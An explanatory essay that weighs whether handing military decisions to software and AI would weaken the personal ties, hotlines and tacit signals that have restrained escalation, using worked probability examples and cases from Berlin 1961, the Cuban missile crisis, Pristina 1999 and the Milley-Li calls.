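# Does automating military decisions erase the personal ties that restrain escalation?

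## How could personal ties restrain escalation?

Rival armed forces can keep a clash from growing in several ways. Commanders who know one another can call, governments can keep a direct line open for emergencies, and ships and aircraft can visibly hold back. Diplomats credit contacts like these with easing some crises, but the same contacts failed in others. Militaries are now giving software, including artificial intelligence (AI), some of the work around these contacts, such as reading reports, judging what a rival intends and choosing a response. Whether restraint survives that change depends on how the contacts produced it.

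On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top officer in the US military, had intelligence that China feared an American attack. He phoned General Li Zuocheng of China's People's Liberation Army to say that none was coming. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, which drew on Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*, Milley reminded Li that they had known each other for five years and promised to call ahead if the United States ever did mean to attack. Milley later told senators he was certain that President Trump had intended no attack and that his job was to convey this (Baldor and Burns, 2021, *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*).

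Li had the harder problem of deciding whether to believe Milley. His own side was worried, and although he knew Milley, a general planning a surprise attack would have given him the same reassurance. Milley could testify to what he said on the phone but not to how Li interpreted it.

Milley's calls with Li involved personal acquaintance, Milley's own judgement about what to say, and official procedure, which are easy to confuse. Milley could have used the same judgement with a stranger. By his account, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, directed the October call, and a further call in January 2021, which the Chinese requested, went through the office of Esper's successor. Software could take over much of the judgement without changing the procedure. The two generals could also stop meeting while the judgement and procedure stayed the same.

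### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, sorts escalation by how it comes about.

- Deliberate escalation: one side steps up the fight on purpose, to gain an advantage, to avoid defeat or to send a warning.
- Inadvertent escalation: one side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Each side's thresholds are partly in its own head, and they move.
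- Accidental escalation: someone bombs the wrong target or strays over a border, or a commander loses control of a unit.

*Dangerous Thresholds* recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements of thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and sound rules of engagement against accidental escalation. A phone call between commanders is a good way to say "that was a mistake" or "we would treat that as an attack". If the enemy has already decided to widen the war, a call can do little except convey a threat.

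Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates a situation without it using two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. The economist Thomas Schelling called the resulting state of mind the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side fears an attack partly because it knows the other side fears one.

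*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an article from the MIT Center for International Studies, finds few historical cases of war breaking out without a decision by policymakers. This is a serious objection to the more dramatic accounts of machines starting wars by accident, but it leaves open why accidental wars are rare. Leaders may be cautious by nature, or they may have had channels that let them act on their caution.

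### Three channels and what they can do

A personal tie is an acquaintance between individuals on opposing sides, built through earlier meetings or calls. A hotline is a permanent direct link between governments or military commands for use in a crisis. A tacit signal is an action meant to show an intention or limit without words, and Schelling called bargaining through such signals tacit bargaining. Back channels are unofficial private lines between governments. They usually run through trusted individuals, so they tend to rest on personal ties.

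Any of these could restrain escalation in four ways.

It can add information. An admiral sees a missile on radar and learns from the other side that it is a scheduled test.

A personal tie can make reassurance credible. An admiral who hears "it's only a test" has to decide whether to believe it, and most of the argument about personal ties is about that decision.

A personal tie can correct an admiral's errors, such as when his radar has misread a flock of birds or his staff has a ship's position wrong by ten miles. Accepting a correction is harder for him than accepting new information, because he has to doubt a report from his own people based on something the adversary told him.

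A conversation between two opposing officers can also delay a decision to shoot, leaving time for better evidence to arrive even if neither believes the other.

The channels differ in how well they do each of the four. A hotline moves information quickly and can buy time, but it doesn't make the person at the other end more honest. A tacit signal, such as pulling a ship back, can be convincing because it leaves the ship worse placed to fight, but it conveys little detail. A personal tie mostly adds credibility.

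### Why an adversary's word counts for little

Fearon asks why rational leaders ever fight when a peaceful split could leave both sides better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

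One of Fearon's answers is that the states cannot find the deal. Each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to lie about both. Fearon models a state that can announce what it would fight for before its rival decides how much to grab. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, the rival should ignore it. If tough words were enough to make the rival grab less, every state would use them, including weak ones, and the rival would learn nothing from them. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

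On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it changed little in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Talk becomes credible when it is hard to fake. A costly signal is an act that a less determined state would not want to take, and Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if he backed down. But several of these raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent.

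Costly signals can also reassure. In Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a state reassures its rival by taking a risk for the sake of cooperation, which works if trustworthy states are more willing to take such risks than untrustworthy ones. For example, a government that grounds its bombers during a crisis makes itself easier to attack, which a government about to launch them would be reluctant to do.

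By this standard, Milley's call was cheap talk. It was private, it moved no forces, and someone planning an attack could have said the same things. There are two ways to argue that the acquaintance mattered anyway.

Fearon allows in his footnotes that words can be credible if the parties deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, for a reputation to be worth protecting. An officer who lies to a counterpart he has dealt with for years damages a reputation he will need later. But in the gunslinger example, a successful surprise attack removes the other man for good, and Fearon points out that no amount of expected future dealing makes cooperation possible between them. Reputation should therefore work fairly well to keep officers honest in a quarrel over a collision at sea, but work badly on the eve of a disarming strike.

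Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that, in practice, leaders judge a counterpart's sincerity by their personal impressions as well as by costly signals. Holmes (2013) notes in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that theorists have largely dismissed meeting in person as cheap talk, while diplomats have long insisted that nothing replaces it. Leaders' impressions can still be wrong. One of Hall and Yarhi-Milo's main cases is Neville Chamberlain's assessment of Germany's sincerity in the late 1930s.

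Personal contact can also lead to hostility. Holmes and Wheeler (2019) propose in *Social bonding in diplomacy* that two people form a positive bond only when they are physically together, closed off from outsiders, attending to the same thing and in a shared mood. If a condition is missing, Holmes and Wheeler expect no bond or a hostile one. After meeting Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet leader had "just beat the hell out of me".

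### Two phone calls: an invented example

The numbers here are made up. They show how much a reassurance can be worth, and to whom.

An officer believes there is a 10% chance that the other side is about to attack. He has a sensor that detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no attack. In 2,000 such crises, an attack would be coming in 200, and the sensor would detect 180 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 180 of the other 1,800. So if the sensor goes off, the chance of an attack is 50%.

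His orders are to strike first if he puts the chance of attack above 30%. He has time for one call.

Suppose he reaches a stranger, who says no attack is coming. An innocent party would say that 95% of the time (occasionally someone is confused or refuses to comment), and an attacker would say it half the time. He would hear this reassurance in 90 of the 180 real attacks and 171 of the 180 false alarms. The chance of an attack after hearing it is therefore 90 in 261, or about 34%, so he strikes.

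Now suppose he reaches a counterpart he has known for years and believes would lie to him only 10% of the time. He would then hear the same words in 18 of the real attacks and 171 of the false alarms. The chance of attack is 18 in 189, about 10%, so he holds fire.

The words were the same in both calls. Only his estimate of how often the caller would lie was different, and any estimate below about 41% would have stopped the strike. If the decision is made before the call, neither counterpart can influence it.

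By the same arithmetic, friendship between officers matters only when the threshold for striking is between roughly 10% and 34%. Below that range, the situation is so bad that even a friend's call would not prevent a strike. Above it, the friendship is not needed. With a threshold of 40% a stranger's call would have been enough, and with a threshold of 60% the officer would not have struck on the alarm alone. The threshold depends largely on crisis stability. The more a side loses by being hit first, the lower the threshold it will choose.

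The 10% also has to include cases where a general reassures his friend in good faith because his own government has not told him about the planned attack. If an attacking government kept its general uninformed 40% of the time, and he then gave the same reassurance he would give if no attack were planned, the chance of attack after the friendly call would be about 32%, and the officer would still strike. Milley's claim to know the president's intentions therefore mattered as much as his five years with Li.

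A personal tie can restrain a strike without making anyone safer, because the 10% is the officer's belief and may be wrong. If his old acquaintance is in fact as likely to lie as a stranger, the officer still holds fire, believing the risk is 10% when it is 34%.

The 10% prior is for a very bad week. In ordinary times the prior is far lower, and it needs to be, since *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in US early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. An officer who began each of those weeks at 10% would repeatedly have reached even odds of a Soviet attack. Had he begun at one in ten thousand, the same alarm would have left the chance below one in a thousand, and he would have had no need to phone anyone.

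### What automation would have to do

"Automation" covers several arrangements. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and suggests assessments, targets or courses of action to a human who decides. An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a human command for each one. An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, but it isn't necessarily autonomous, since a pilot may be steering it remotely. AI-to-AI interaction occurs when the systems of opposing sides react to each other's moves. This can happen even when a person approves every step on both sides, if the approvals are quick and nearly automatic.

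Armed forces already use the first two widely. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for combining intelligence and speeding up targeting, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a period that included the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Russia has some drone and cruise-missile designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. For AI systems facing each other in a crisis, the evidence comes mainly from simulations such as those in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

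None of this removes a channel just by existing. Each of the four effects would have to fail in its own way.

Automation would remove the information that personal ties provide only if it kept the counterpart's words out of the decision or left him with nothing to share. The first would happen if software built the assessment from sensor data and nobody entered what he said on the phone. The second could happen if he commanded machines that choose their own actions, since he may not know why one of them turned towards the border.

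A personal assurance would lose credibility if the person giving it no longer controlled what his side did. An officer can vouch for himself, less surely for his superiors, and hardly at all for software he did not write and cannot predict. Assurances could also be forged. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists AI-generated disinformation among the things that could spoil crisis communication, and there is little reason to trust a reassuring voice that might be synthetic. By contrast, *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have gained credibility because humans had less control over them. But that lack of control ought to make a promise to hold fire less credible, because the person promising may be unable to stop the machine.

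Error correction would fail only if the officer stopped doubting the alarm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that decision-support systems may worsen it, especially under stress. In the invented example, suppose the officer believes that his sensor gives false alarms 1% of the time, when the true figure is still 10%. He now reads the alarm as a 91% chance of attack. His trusted counterpart's reassurance lowers that only to about 51%, and he strikes. The tie is as strong as before, but his excessive faith in the machine outweighs it. A confident-looking figure on a screen can also hide uncertainty that, according to CSET, no system can eliminate, such as uncertainty about what an enemy will do next.

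Time is the easiest of the four to remove, and losing it means losing the other three. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the concern that shorter decision times could undermine hotline calls, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes Cold War restraint partly to decisions that took hours rather than seconds. Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) goes further, arguing that crisis management at machine speed would filter out subtle signals and careful diplomacy even when the evidence of an adversary's intentions was clear. Johnson also says that his case is mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

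The same software could also give commanders more time, by detecting a launch earlier or by sorting reports that now take their staff hours. Johnson accepts that AI tools may on the face of it leave commanders longer to deliberate, though he expects the faster pace of war to use up the gain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether AI will help crisis management as much as it harms it. A commander who saves ten minutes can spend them on the phone to the other side if striking first would gain him little, but he will not call, whoever he knows there, if he believes that the other side's systems will act within one minute.

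## Have commanders and envoys who knew each other defused crises?

Negotiators tend to say yes. Robert Jervis, opening *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), remarked that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the other side. The roundtable debated the most developed theory of how such relations could defuse crises, from Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018).

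Wheeler argues that once leaders see another country as an enemy, they explain away its friendly gestures. He thinks costly signals don't solve this, because the receiver decides whether a gesture looks costly. In his account, two leaders who meet in person, and who each accept that the other may be acting out of fear, can come to care about each other's security and stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Wheeler calls this bonded trust and distinguishes it from calculative trust, which rests on an estimate of the odds. The officer in the invented example, who put his old acquaintance's chance of lying at 10%, had only calculative trust.

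Holmes argues in William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* that a mirroring system in the brain lets people simulate what the person in front of them is thinking, and that phone calls, cables and emails do not have this effect. If he is right, commanders who can only phone each other in a crisis must rely on what they learned about each other in earlier meetings.

The claim of Hall and Yarhi-Milo is more modest. It describes how leaders judge sincerity, and leaves open whether they judge it well.

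People who think personal ties restrain escalation often cite the four crises below. For each one, it helps to ask what would have been lost if a stranger in the same job had sent the same message.

### Bolshakov, the tanks and the missiles

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as an embassy press attaché. In 1958, before Bolshakov took that post, his friend Frank Holeman, a reporter, had worked with another Soviet intelligence officer to relay messages between Richard Nixon and Khrushchev. TIME credits those messages with easing tension over West Berlin. In May 1961 Holeman introduced Bolshakov to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. Bolshakov and Kennedy then met often, in some periods two or three times a month, according to Kempe's *Berlin 1961* (2011).

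That October, American officials and East German border guards quarrelled over access to East Berlin. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US official, said in an interview for the National Security Archive that the quarrel grew by its own momentum. An American official came back with a platoon of military police, who pushed their way through. Similar incidents followed for a couple of days, and the Americans brought up tanks fitted with bulldozer blades. Soviet and American tanks then faced each other at the Checkpoint Charlie crossing, until the Soviet tanks pulled back and then the American ones did too. Robert Kennedy later claimed he had asked Bolshakov to get the tanks out within 24 hours.

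The evidence that Robert Kennedy's meetings with Georgi Bolshakov helped end the 1961 tank standoff in Berlin is thin. Kennedy took no notes at the meetings and reported on them only to his brother, by word of mouth. Frederick Kempe had to piece the exchanges together from an oral history he found unsatisfying, Soviet records, and the memories of Bolshakov and others. He places several meetings around the time of the standoff, but the timing doesn't show that they led to the tanks' withdrawal, which Khrushchev may have wanted anyway.

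If Kennedy's account is true, a private request let Khrushchev withdraw without seeming to obey a public demand, which an official note might not have allowed. The request also carried weight because it came from the president's brother. Neither advantage required Bolshakov and Kennedy to like each other.

A year later the same channel did damage. In 1962 Bolshakov passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, and in October American spy planes photographed nuclear missiles there. Bolshakov may well have believed what he said. Kempe describes him as little more than a messenger who knew little of Khrushchev's real thinking and whose topics and phrasing Moscow controlled. President Kennedy had at first hidden the contacts even from his top cabinet members, so he had no independent way to check on Bolshakov.

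The broken assurance made the crisis more personal. On the evening of 23 October, Robert Kennedy visited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, visibly agitated. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports Kennedy saying that the president "feels deceived" and that relations between the two leaders had been badly damaged. A government takes a lie from a confidant harder than one in a rival's official note, which seldom surprises it.

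The channel also misled Moscow. According to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017), two journalists met Bolshakov on 23 October at Robert Kennedy's request, and both suggested swapping the Soviet missiles in Cuba for the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The president had apparently not authorised this, and had insisted the day before that he would discuss the Jupiters after the Soviet missiles had gone. On the evening of the 23rd, Robert Kennedy told his brother about the contacts but left out the swap.

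A newspaper column proposed the same swap on 24 October, and Khrushchev publicly demanded it on the 27th. The crisis had been close to a settlement the day before, but he now seemed to be hardening his position. The American Interest argues that Bolshakov's report and the column probably did much to prompt the demand. Khrushchev's motives are hard to establish, but the dates are consistent with this explanation, and officials who spoke for the president on the record would have been less likely to suggest an offer he had ruled out.

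Dobrynin (1962) reported to Moscow on 5 November that Robert Kennedy had promised Bolshakov, a Soviet officer, a meeting with the president and never arranged it. Kennedy had stopped seeing Bolshakov. Dobrynin also suspected that Kennedy was behind a newspaper article about Bolshakov's secret role by Alsop, a columnist and Kennedy family friend. Once the American press had revealed that role, Bolshakov was of little further use to either side.

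### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, 27 October 1962

On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Robert Kennedy (1962) recorded in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* that he phoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 that evening, at the request of the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and asked him to come to the Justice Department.

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone, but Dobrynin's account does not read like a conversation between friends. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) told Moscow that Kennedy began with the lost plane and the military's demand to answer fire with fire. Dobrynin interrupted to ask what right American planes had to fly over Cuba.

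According to The American Interest, Robert Kennedy's main message was that war was close and that Washington would make its critical decisions within 12 to 24 hours. He was probably not bluffing. Two days later, the president told his commanders, in a meeting he secretly recorded, that he had decided on Saturday night to begin air strikes on Tuesday. Robert Kennedy also said that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey in the coming months, but he described this as something the United States already intended to do, not as part of a bargain.

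Someone had to deliver that second message in person, because Turkey would have objected to a written offer and the administration did not want anyone to see a trade. Moscow also had to believe that the messenger spoke for the president, so the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, was an obvious choice. Dobrynin had been ambassador for only about seven months, and four days earlier Robert Kennedy had been accusing the Soviet government of deceit. Kennedy's kinship with the president mattered more here than his acquaintance with the ambassador. The American Interest goes further and calls this meeting the front channel, since Kennedy was giving an accredited ambassador a line that the president's top advisers had just discussed.

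The meeting probably didn't change Khrushchev's mind either. Before Dobrynin's cable arrived, he had already told the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's top body, that he meant to give in. The cable did make Moscow hurry, which mattered because air strikes were planned for Tuesday.

Because Kennedy made his promise privately, the two sides argued for decades about what he had promised, a dispute traced in an essay published by the National Security Archive. A signed note would have prevented the argument, but the administration could not have sent one. In memoirs that appeared in 1974, Khrushchev wrote that Kennedy had agreed to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, though he called the pledge symbolic because the missiles were obsolete. Many scholars came to suspect a secret swap. The American Interest still objects to the word "trade".

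### Jackson and Zavarzin at Pristina airport

In June 1999, after three months of bombing Yugoslavia, NATO was about to move into Kosovo when a column of Russian soldiers raced to the airport at Pristina and occupied it. According to *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (Fox, 1999), General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces, first ordered British and French airborne troops to seize the airfield on 11 June. He later told Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, to block the runway. Jackson refused, supposedly saying, "I'm not going to start World War Three for you."

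Accounts of the quarrel differ, and Forces News' *Former British Army chief General Sir Mike Jackson dies aged 80* cautions that "recollections may vary". It places Jackson's refusal during the standoff, while The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* dates the quarrel to 24 June, almost two weeks after the Russians arrived. The Irish Times also reported a claim that Jackson had sought and received backing from London. If so, he had more support than the usual story suggests.

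There is no sign in the accounts of the standoff that Jackson already knew the Russian commander, General Viktor Zavarzin. Adrian Freer, the British brigadier who dealt with the Russians on the spot, recalled in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo* that the first talks on the airfield were very strained and nobody knew whether they would work. Jackson believed the two sides could settle things in a "soldier-like" way. He spoke Russian and, according to Forces News, brought a hip flask of whisky. Freer stayed overnight and ate with the Russians.

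The shared whisky probably gets too much credit for defusing the crisis. Freer says it soon became clear that evicting the Russians was out of the question for diplomatic reasons. The dangerous idea had come from Jackson's own superior, and Jackson stopped it by using his own judgement. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, and Vasily Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962, also relied on their own judgement, and neither had any tie to the Americans.

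Talking in person still helped a little. Soldiers who share a runway and meals are less likely to mistake a truck moving at night for a threat, and letters between capitals could not have had that effect. But Zavarzin's previous dealings with the West do not seem to have restrained him. He was Russia's military representative to NATO at the time, so he must have known the alliance better than most Russian officers, yet he still raced its troops to the airport.

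### Milley and Li

Milley and Li met in Beijing in August 2016, when Milley was head of the US Army (photographs in Schogol (2021), *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials*). Milley, in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, lists four later calls between December 2019 and January 2021, all on a secure video link. He could reach Li only by sending a request through the American embassy's defence attachés to a Chinese military office, and setting up a call took days if not weeks.

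The two generals had agreed to talk every quarter, but they went more than six months without a call, from April to October 2020. During that time, Washington and Beijing closed each other's consulates and Chinese officials complained that the United States was preparing an attack.

Esper told Milley to contact Li on 22 October, and Milley and Li spoke on the 30th. Milley was repeating an official reassurance that had already reached Beijing by other routes. Defence officials from the two countries had held a video call on 20 October and a working group on crisis communications on the 28th and 29th. Also on the 29th, a Chinese military spokesperson said publicly that Esper had assured China that the United States had no plan to start a military crisis.

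Milley did make some personal remarks. He reminded Li how long they had known each other, said "Trust me", and spoke of calling him before an attack. Whether this helped Li believe him is unknown. On 31 December the Chinese side asked for another call, which suggests that it found the calls useful, was still worried, or both. The request came six days before rioters stormed the US Capitol, so the riot did not prompt the January call, although in Woodward and Costa's book Milley uses the call to calm Li about the riot. Milley's timeline ends on 30 January with reports that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness. By then the United States had a new president, which may explain the change better than the calls do.

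Milley's critics said he had exceeded his role. Senator Marco Rubio accused him of contemplating a "treasonous leak" and urged President Biden to fire him, and Representative Vicky Hartzler told him he should resign. The Washington Times (2021) reported the charge that he had gone around civilian leaders, and DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) notes that the book called the calls secret.

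Milley has the stronger case on procedure. According to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), he told senators that eight people sat in on the October call and eleven on the January one, that he coordinated both with the defence secretary's staff, and that he personally told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the January call. He also offered the committee his emails, phone logs and witnesses.

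The promise to call ahead is harder to defend. Milley's own account to Hartzler was less definite than the book's. He said he had told Li that tensions would build before any war, that officials would be phoning back and forth, and that "I'll probably give you a call". But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and passes on orders. He is outside the chain of command, as Milley testified, and has no authority to offer an adversary notice of an attack.

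This promise was also the one thing no official message would have contained, and it could have made matters worse. If Li believed it, he would have read Milley's silence as a sign of peace. A president who wanted to attack by surprise would then only have needed to keep Milley uninformed.

### How well do leaders read each other?

At Munich in 1938, Hitler told Chamberlain that he had no designs on the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain agreed to hand over its border region, the Sudetenland. German troops were in Prague within six months. In 2001 George W. Bush met Vladimir Putin and said he "was able to get a sense of his soul". His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, later said that Bush had trusted Putin naively and that Putin had betrayed him. Sceptics cite both cases, and add that leaders lie, change their minds and lose office, so even an accurate judgment of a leader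 can stop being useful.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo compare Chamberlain with Ronald Reagan, who used his personal impressions to judge Soviet sincerity in the late 1980s. Reagan was right about Gorbachev, using much the same method that had misled Chamberlain about Hitler. The method may still be better than guessing, but two famous cases can't show by how much. Leaders who plan to cheat also have the strongest motive to seem sincere. Wheeler and Holmes use the term "fake bonding" for cases where one leader pretends to feel warmth in order to lull the other. Wheeler has raised the possibility that Kim Jong-un was doing this to Donald Trump.

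Personal contact before the 1961 Vienna summit helped Moscow understand Washington, but not the reverse. Kempe describes a first conversation of about five hours between Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov, who then cabled a full report to Moscow. Khrushchev learned that the president wanted a summit, feared looking weak, and did not want to negotiate over Berlin. The president learned nothing new about Khrushchev, and his brother came away with the false impression that Khrushchev would accept American conditions for the summit. Khrushchev, the better informed of the two leaders, then browbeat Kennedy in Vienna.

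Wheeler's own evidence is modest. He studies three relationships: American and Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers in 1999, and Barack Obama's approach to Iran. Only the first produced both bonded trust and an agreement. Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif did come to trust each other after meeting in Lahore, but neither could guarantee the conduct of Pakistan's generals, who sabotaged the result. Within months the two countries were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir.

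Janice Stein, one of Wheeler's reviewers, doubts that leaders need to bond. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Israel in 1977, and though he and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, most senior Israeli leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly. The peace treaty that followed has lasted. Wheeler answers that Begin did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that it took Jimmy Carter's mediation to get a treaty. Stein seems to have the stronger point, since the two leaders reached a treaty without a bond, even if Carter deserves the credit.

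Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer, finds Wheeler's theory circular. He argues that leaders must sense each other's trustworthiness before they can bond, but also that bonding is what lets them read each other accurately. She adds that the theory explains past meetings better than it predicts which future ones will work.

Holmes's best example comes from peacetime. In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer, an unusually realistic exercise that simulated an escalating war, and the Soviet Union readied nuclear forces in response. By his account, the scare convinced Reagan that he had to meet a Soviet leader and explain himself. That led to his meetings with Gorbachev and eventually to a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The example is a good argument that meetings can wind down a rivalry over several years. But the restraint during the exercise itself came from Leonard Perroots,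 a US Air Force intelligence officer who decided alone, without calling anyone in Moscow, not to raise Western readiness in response to the Soviet alert.

### What the statistics can show

Four anecdotes are a poor basis for policy, and there is little quantitative evidence to add to them. Druckman and Wallensteen (2021), in *Summit Meetings*, call the systematic study of summit diplomacy "remarkably scant" and offer a dataset of meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders. Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025), in *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, released the first global dataset of leaders' foreign trips, partly because researchers had not been able to study how such visits affect conflict. Data on soldiers' meetings are newer still. *Diplomats in Camouflage* (2026) introduced a record of China's public military-diplomatic meetings from 2000 to 2023, and noted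 that earlier work had looked largely at civilians. All three works mainly provide data that could be used to test whether personal ties defuse crises.

The closest available evidence concerns military training. In *Training Foreign Militaries for Peace*, Fabian (2021) studied the American programme that brings foreign officers to the United States for courses. He combined data on the programme with records of militarised disputes between states from 1976 to 2007, which he numbers at 3,558 in a summary for Stratagem. Using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an event, he found that countries that received more of this training were less likely to start disputes. Recipients were also less likely to escalate disputes they were already in.

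That is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about personal ties. Fabian proposes that the courses improve officers' judgement, so that they come home with a better grasp of the losses war brings and advise their governments against it. The officers also get to know Americans, while their country's disputes may be with a neighbour whose officers they have never met.

Selection is also a problem, and it would affect a study of rivals even more. Governments mostly hold exchanges with countries they already get on with. An invented example has 100 pairs of countries, and exchanges have no effect on disputes. Fifty pairs are relaxed, with a 10% chance of a dispute in a given year, and fifty are hostile, with a 40% chance. Forty of the relaxed pairs and ten of the hostile pairs hold military exchanges.

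| | Relaxed pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 40 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16% |
| No exchanges | 10 | 40 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 34% |

Exchanges seem to halve the risk in this example, even though it assumes they have no effect. If governments instead sent delegations mainly where they expected trouble, the two rates would be reversed and exchanges would seem to raise the risk. Researchers can adjust for trade, alliances and past disputes, but they can't easily adjust for foreign ministry officials' private sense that relations are about to worsen, which leads them to cancel visits.

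No study named here isolates the effect of acquaintance between officers of rival states. A better design would find ties that ended for reasons unrelated to the rivalry, such as an officer's scheduled retirement or sudden death, and compare the next incident with earlier ones. Retirements and deaths are common, but crises between the same two commands are rare, so even this design would take a long time to give a clear answer.

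### How ties disappear without any AI

These ties are fragile even without automation, because officers rotate through posts every few years and then retire. Contact can also lapse quickly, as Milley's did in the winter of 2020. On 1 November he asked his staff to arrange another call with Li before the 20th. President Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November. In mid-December the Chinese military refused to attend the annual US-Chinese meeting on safety at sea, and Milley and Li did not speak again until January.

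Governments also cut contact on purpose, and tend to do so when relations are worst. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between US and Chinese regional commanders and the two militaries' maritime safety meetings. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military contact.

Milley retired that autumn, and General Liu Zhenli had already replaced Li as head of China's joint staff. In December 2023 Liu spoke by video with Milley's successor, General Charles Brown, which could have begun a new tie. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating Liu and General Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior uniformed officer. Zhang had met Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, in Beijing in August 2024.

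Not every removed officer was a foreign contact of this kind. Admiral Miao Hua, whom the Communist Party expelled in October 2025 with eight other senior officers, had run the military's political work, a largely domestic job. But the investigations of Liu and Zhang took away two of the few top Chinese officers with whom senior Americans had recently spoken at any length.

The video link that Milley used can survive all of this, even if the people at each end do not know each other. In the invented example, a stranger's reassurance did not stop the strike. A new Chinese commander can rebuild the acquaintance in a few years if his government lets him. But after seeing what happened to his predecessors, he may be reluctant to become known as a general the Americans trust.

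## Do hotlines work, and why do they go unanswered?

A hotline between two offices can stay open after the officers who used it retire or fall from favour. The best-known hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and were guessing at what Moscow wanted. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. Other governments have since set up hotlines, and some have often declined to answer them.

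### What a hotline is

The Washington-Moscow hotline originally carried text, not calls on the red telephone of popular myth. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes two terminals with teletype machines, which print messages sent over a wire, connected by a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. The two governments later moved the link to satellite, then fax, and in 2008 to email.

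The Moscow-Washington hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line. Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that the planners chose text because they thought a call could make war more likely, through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. A leader reading a printed message could stop and think before answering. The planners gave up most of what Holmes values in a meeting, though that may have seemed a small loss after Kennedy's experience in Vienna.

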